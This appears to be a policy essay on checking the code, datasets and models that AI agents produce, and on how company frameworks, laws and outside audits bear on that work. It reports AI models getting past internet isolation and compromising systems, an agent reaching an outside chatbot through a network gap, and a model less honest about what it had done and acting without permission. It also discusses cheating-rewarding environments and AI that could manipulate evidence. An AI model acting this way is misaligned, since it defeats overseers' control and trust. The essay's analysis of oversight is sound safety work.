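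- If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader can each veto the run.
- If a new problem undermines the case, a plan prepared in advance pauses every affected run.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* points out that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. The dissent is meant to counter this, but it will help only if its writer has enough time and access, and doesn't need the training team's goodwill for a promotion.

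In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi says the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI carries them out in full, but he doubts they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about listing risks one by one, presumably because the dangerous one may not be on the list. He would give more people a veto, including the board and technical staff.

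The escaped-defect formula also suggests adding an estimate of how many environments that reward cheating remain after review, and of what the model might learn from them. If a run uses 10,000 environments, 2% of them reward cheating and the reviewing agents find 90% of those, 20 remain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments, and the claim that agents reviewed every environment is hard to defend without such an estimate.

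The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, so a model could satisfy them and still reach staff or customers without a further safety argument. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also required a separate safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. That month OpenAI signed up four outside assessors to complement the safety cases, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

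### The process applied to a kernel

Suppose an agent rewrites the attention kernel in a company's assistant and cuts the cost of running the model by 3%. A fault in the new kernel could ruin every answer, so it ranks high, although the company can restore the old one within minutes.

An engineer supplies the reference implementation and takes the input sizes from real requests, keeping some hidden from the agent. A prover shows that the new kernel computes the same formula as the reference, and tests with ordinary numbers check for rounding errors. The engineer then installs the kernel together with any other new ones, because kernels that pass on their own can fail when combined. The provenance record lists the chip, the compiler and the versions of the surrounding kernels, because the approval applies only to that combination.

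For the first stage, the company chooses 1% of its servers, including some with each type of chip. The old and new kernels process the same requests on these servers, and a program compares the resulting next-token probabilities. This can reveal a numerical fault long before a user complains. The company repeats the comparison whenever an agent changes the compiler or the batch size.

If a fault turns up later, the company restores the old kernel and then looks for training runs that used the new one. Answers the model generated with the faulty kernel may already be in another model's training data.

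These checks might take an engineer two weeks. If the company spends $20 million a year on serving the model, a 3% saving is worth $600,000 a year, far more than the checks cost. A new version of a rarely used kernel that would save only $2,000 isn't worth checking, so the company should keep the old one.

### The process applied to a safety-trained model

Suppose AARs have made the same assistant less sycophantic by training it on 2,400 examples. Nobody has a version of the assistant that is known to behave correctly, so people have no reference to compare the result with. Before the work begins, they have to decide what counts as sycophancy and how much performance in other areas they would give up to reduce it. If they will accept a loss of at most 2 points in instruction-following, they need a test that can detect a 2-point loss. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes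 about 970 questions, which implies roughly 2,200 for a 2-point difference.

At a minute per example, one person can read all 2,400 examples in a working week, which is little work for a change that reaches every user. That person might notice, for instance, that the assistant in the examples contradicts the user even when the user is right.

Audits come after the last stage of training, and at least some should use another developer's model. Staff then test the new version, with instructions to look for flattery and for the opposite fault, needless disagreement. This time, a few testers' sense that the model is slightly off should be enough to delay the release. The company next releases the model to a small share of users and doesn't judge the result by their ratings alone. It keeps the old weights ready to restore throughout.

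In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. If a rejected model wrote data or scored answers while staff were trying it out, the company still has those data and scores, and models from the same base are the most likely to pick up the rejected model's traits from them. The company should find them and keep them out of the next training run.

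## Company rules, outside audit and law

Almost nothing requires an AI company to test its reviewers by planting faults for them to find, or to trace every model that learned from a bad dataset. The leading companies have published rules on AI that does AI research, and several governments regulate the largest developers, but most of these rules concern what a model can do, how fast models are improving, or how to stop a model from escaping or attacking someone. A company could comply with nearly all of them and still release a model with a dangerous defect, such as an assistant that makes up drug doses when it answers in Portuguese.

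### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold for automated research if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years' normal progress in one year. If a company normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall, a doubling would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. This is a stricter test than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

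The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused much of the doubling. Further acceleration must also look likely if the trend continues.

People with inside access still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached this point by July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the example above, that would make the gain 76-fold instead of 81-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR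 and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought they had.

Anthropic may also recognise an acceleration too late. It warned investors of this risk in October 2026, and a week later it added that this had happened before. Its November decision to treat the threshold as met therefore used forecasts, which the policy allows. Outsiders can't check those forecasts because METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish.

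The measurement also depends on artifacts that agents make. If an agent writes a benchmark whose scorer rewards cheating, a new model that cheats more will look more capable, and progress will seem faster than it is.

### What Anthropic does at the threshold

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals, "not hard commitments". They include ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better internal attempts to break the company's safeguards.

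Anthropic finished the last of these in October, months ahead of schedule. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who find weaknesses. So Anthropic has completed at least some of its goals. But this goal concerns people who might misuse Claude to make weapons, and does not address faulty datasets.

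The goal most directly relevant to agent-made work is called "eyes on everything". Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The AI would also look for "training processes or data that are out of line with the public Constitution", the document that describes how Claude should behave.

That is a narrow check on artifacts. It could catch training examples that teach flattery, but it would miss a dataset with no Portuguese or a kernel that adds up only half a column, because neither contradicts the Constitution. The AI that reads the logs may also misunderstand something in the same way as the agent that did the work.

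Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody has trained its models towards dangerous goals, even by accident. Anthropic says AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments, so developers should consider that AI could have manipulated key evidence. That evidence would include agent-made evaluation results. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, but it promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

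Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, gets a nearly complete version and has 30 days to comment publicly.

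It isn't clear whether this duty applies yet, since Anthropic based its November decision on future models, but METR has reviewed the reports anyway. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was too small and too coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

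Those are useful findings about a company's reasoning. Finding out whether a particular dataset was sound would take a different kind of review.

### OpenAI's rules before and after July 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

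Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has to strengthen its security when a model reaches the High capability level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that the company had not yet specified how it would respond at the Critical level. The framework calls for halting further development at that level until OpenAI has done so. It sets no specific requirements for the code, data or test results that agents produce.

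OpenAI and its critics have also disagreed about when the rules apply. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts said that OpenAI should have added safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the High level for hacking. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Outsiders can't settle such disputes when a company writes its own rules and decides what they mean.

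OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some training and announced that it was rewriting its safety framework.

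OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident as one of two reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment during training. The other was early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet, but in November it described the safeguards it now uses. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the details:

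- Frontier models train without internet access, and OpenAI monitors everything they generate.
- A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.
- Before staff can use a model outside isolation, it has to pass tests that include replays of real programming sessions.
- For staff who use the company's programming agent, a reviewing program normally checks risky actions and sends them back.

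On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job.

These safeguards deal with what a model does and what it can access. An agent could still write a bad dataset offline, under full monitoring, without running a risky command. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training address this problem more directly because they cover training data and environments.

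### Google DeepMind and the three frameworks compared

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

The company runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is nearing a capability threshold. It responds by tightening security for the weights and, for advanced research abilities, by preparing a safety case before large-scale internal use. This timing is sensible because models are often used internally before they are released. The writers of the safety case decide whether it covers the artifacts the model later makes.

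| Company | Threshold | Main evidence | What follows | Specific requirement for artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI replaces all researchers, or progress doubles | Capability trends, forecasts and a judgement about the cause | Roadmap goals, logs and risk reports | AI checks training data and processes against the Constitution |
| OpenAI | High: an engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: full automation | Comparison with research in 2024 | Security at High, a halt at Critical until OpenAI specifies safeguards | None in the framework, but separate guidelines cover data and environments |
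| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress, or full automation of a team's work | Early-warning tests | Security and a safety case for internal use | None |

A threshold based on the speed of progress is a poor way to decide when agents' work must be checked. Suppose one company is progressing twice as fast as before, and people closely review everything important that its agents make. Another is progressing only 20% faster, but it trains its models on agent-written data that nobody has read. Only the first company would have to act under a rule like Anthropic's, although faulty work may well put users of the second company's products at greater risk.

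### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose largest models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. These developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risk that covers the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these internal risks.

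Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Invented drug doses would probably not meet the definition, even if they harmed hundreds of people one at a time. A poisoned dataset could meet it only if it led to one of the listed incidents.

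The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a rule about artifacts. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most developers must document where their training data came from, how they filtered it and how they checked for unsuitable sources. They must also publish a summary of the training content, and the Commission's template for it covers synthetic data and the models that generated it. If a model turns out to have a hidden trait, that information could help identify which later models learned from its output.

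Complete documentation doesn't guarantee good data, and the documentation duties don't require developers to say who wrote a kernel or whether an agent produced the test results. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider.

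New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. How well those audits check agent-made work will depend largely on whether auditors examine the work itself or only confirm that a company followed its own published framework.

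| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it covers that bears on agent-made work |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | Documentation of training data, and systemic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Begins January 2027 | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audits |

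*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two bills in the US Congress that would add federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover, among other things, internal models that, without prompting, show they can substantially speed up or automate AI research. Neither provision would obviously require reporting of a dataset defect that got past checks.

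Companies now publish compliance documents separate from their main frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties, including those under California's act and the EU code, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic has a similar document. Its critic Nathan Calvin, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest promises about internal use remain voluntary, and the company can revise them. It revised its scaling policy often in 2026, listing four versions between February and May and another in July.

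### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

Earlier that month Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. OpenAI signed up its four outside assessors in November, so both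 companies had taken steps on their pledges within three months.

An embedded evaluator could, for example, open a dataset, ask who wrote a test, or run a suspect kernel, which the reader of a risk report can't do. So far METR's published work at Anthropic has mostly concerned the pace of research and the risks of faster progress. Asking evaluators who already have this access to examine a few artifacts would be a fairly small step.

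For its November review, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. Those terms are decent, but readers still have to trust METR on the points that matter most. Zvi notes that the redactions included the analysis of what might slow the research down.

Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. Evaluators who expect to need access again may soften their criticism, though METR's blunt review in May suggests it did not.

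### Proposals for new rules

Amodei wants legislation to include, at a minimum, risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and broader measures to pace development. Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad federal laws that would override state laws. This position seems to conflict with a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, which Calvin says would have displaced significant parts of state law.

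The speed limit, a wait before a company could use a new model to improve later ones, would give testers more time but wouldn't require anyone to look for faults. Some evidence suggests that slowing down helps. Anthropic says that the delay to its next model let it move staff to security and monitoring, and that it fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and they were security weaknesses rather than faulty artifacts.

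In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes common limits based on capability instead of time. The company favours measuring capability by perplexity (how badly a model predicts text), alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity has weaknesses for this purpose. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them on its own internal code. A model could also predict text extremely well on average and still invent doses in one language.

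Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are less sure that slowing AI down would be worthwhile. If a slowdown became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automation in advance and then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Meanwhile, they recommend 23 preparatory steps on topics such as transparency, government expertise, verification technology and diplomacy.

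One proposal would have companies voluntarily share how far they have automated their research. Legal duties would cover only risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. Incident reports look most promising for the artifacts that agents make. If companies had to report a dataset that damaged two later models as a research incident, others could learn from it.

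Sarma and colleagues emphasise security. Research agents have an insider's access to a company's code, data and models, so someone who took control of one could subtly influence later systems. Protecting the agents would reduce that danger but would not prevent accidental mistakes. Toner and colleagues favour better indicators and carefully designed transparency rules, since the public depends almost entirely on companies' voluntary releases for information. AISI's planned voluntary standards could provide some of these.

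Piper (2026) makes a broader case for regulation in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*. She argues that companies intend to hand over so much research to AI systems that people will mostly read AI-written reports about experiments the systems ran. If so, a rule that only requires more reports could leave regulators relying on AI-written accounts, as the company's managers would. To avoid this, someone outside the company would have to examine the work itself.

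### Objections to outside audit

OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Auditing artifacts would mainly take people's time. If an auditor picks 60 released artifacts at random and finds that the company's evidence was adequate for all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the company's releases lack adequate evidence, by the same calculation as for rare failures. If each artifact takes one person a week, five people need 12 weeks, about as long as METR spent at Anthropic.

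That isn't much for a company with billions in revenue, but it would be a serious burden for a start-up, which is a good reason to follow California and set a high revenue threshold.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Fist and colleagues argue that the leading companies probably know most of the general technical trends already, and that the public interest in how companies automate research outweighs commercial concerns. This argument works for statistics on automation but is weaker for artifacts such as training data or the fastest kernels, because a rival would gain a lot from a copy of them.

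Auditors can judge an artifact without publishing it. They could work on the company's computers and release only their methods, their conclusions and a description of anything they weren't allowed to see. Anthropic already plans something similar for risk reports, with reviewers who see almost everything and must keep confidential details secret.

Another objection is that few people know how to do such audits. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports. Auditing artifacts requires even more varied skills. An expert in testing whether a model could help build a weapon may know little about GPU programming and may not read Portuguese. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report among several reviewers, and an artifact audit would also need to be divided.

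A regulator could also test the auditors by asking a company to hide 20 known faults among the artifacts they will examine. If the auditors find only eight, a clean report from them is weak evidence that the artifacts have no faults.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that nobody has shown that agents' released work is worse than people's. Experts also disagree about how far automation will go, and Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement. Burdensome new rules could delay useful products to prevent faults that ordinary testing would have caught.

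Fist and colleagues suggest a sensible standard for policy under this uncertainty: a policy should impose little burden or have clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. Good record-keeping meets this standard fairly easily, because a company that knows which models were trained on a faulty dataset can recall them whether an agent or a person made the mistake. A long compulsory wait before using each new model is harder to justify by this standard, because it delays good work along with bad.

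The same reasoning suggests that audits shouldn't be limited to agent-made artifacts. If only those artifacts required an expensive audit, companies would have an incentive to get an engineer to change two lines and then call the work human. It would be better to select artifacts for audit by how much harm a fault could do.

### What an auditor would need to see

Auditors should choose what to examine from a complete list of released artifacts, such as a dataset meant to stop an assistant from inventing answers. If the company chose, it would naturally offer its best work.

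The first thing to establish is that this is the dataset the model trained on. The auditor calculates the file's hash and compares it with the training logs, which neither the agent nor its supervisors should be able to edit. Then the auditor needs several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The original request and limits, with dates | Whether the company changed its standard after seeing the results |
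| The agent's instructions and working records | Whether it followed the request, and which shortcuts it considered |
| The sources, and any models that wrote or scored data | Whether it could carry a fault or trait from an earlier model |
| Every version that the agent submitted, with scores | How much of the final score could be luck |
| The held-out test and a log of its use | Whether repeated attempts had worn the test out |
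| Review records and results on planted faults | How much a human or AI approval is worth |
| Complaints, later test results and a list of descendants | Whether a fault escaped and where it could have spread |

Companies can easily leave out the record of discarded versions, and they have little reason to keep it. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a score of 79% came from a single attempt or was the best of 150.

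The auditor should also read some of the data. Reading 300 randomly chosen conversations takes five hours at a minute each. If none has a fault that a reader can recognise, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the conversations do. Reading wouldn't reveal that Portuguese is missing, because each conversation might be good on its own. To find that, the auditor has to compare the languages in the dataset with those that customers speak.

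The company should then let the auditor test the models from before and after this training on at least 1,000 questions that neither the agent nor the company has seen, with a separate set for dangerous subjects such as medicine. The two models should differ only in this dataset. If the company mixed in other changes and kept no such pair, it may have to train two small copies, one with the dataset and one without. The auditor also needs the product's real serving settings.

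The auditor should also check whether the company followed its own rules, as they stood on the day of release. If the rules required a person to read 500 conversations and the log shows that someone approved the dataset after reading 40, the auditor should report this even if the dataset turns out to be fine. Anthropic already plans a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its main procedures, and that check could include a few such cases.

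Even with all this, the auditor couldn't certify that the dataset has no faults. The auditor could fairly reach a narrower conclusion, for example that the evidence supports using the dataset for an assistant in English and Spanish, but that nobody has tested it in Portuguese, so the company should limit medical answers in Portuguese until someone does.
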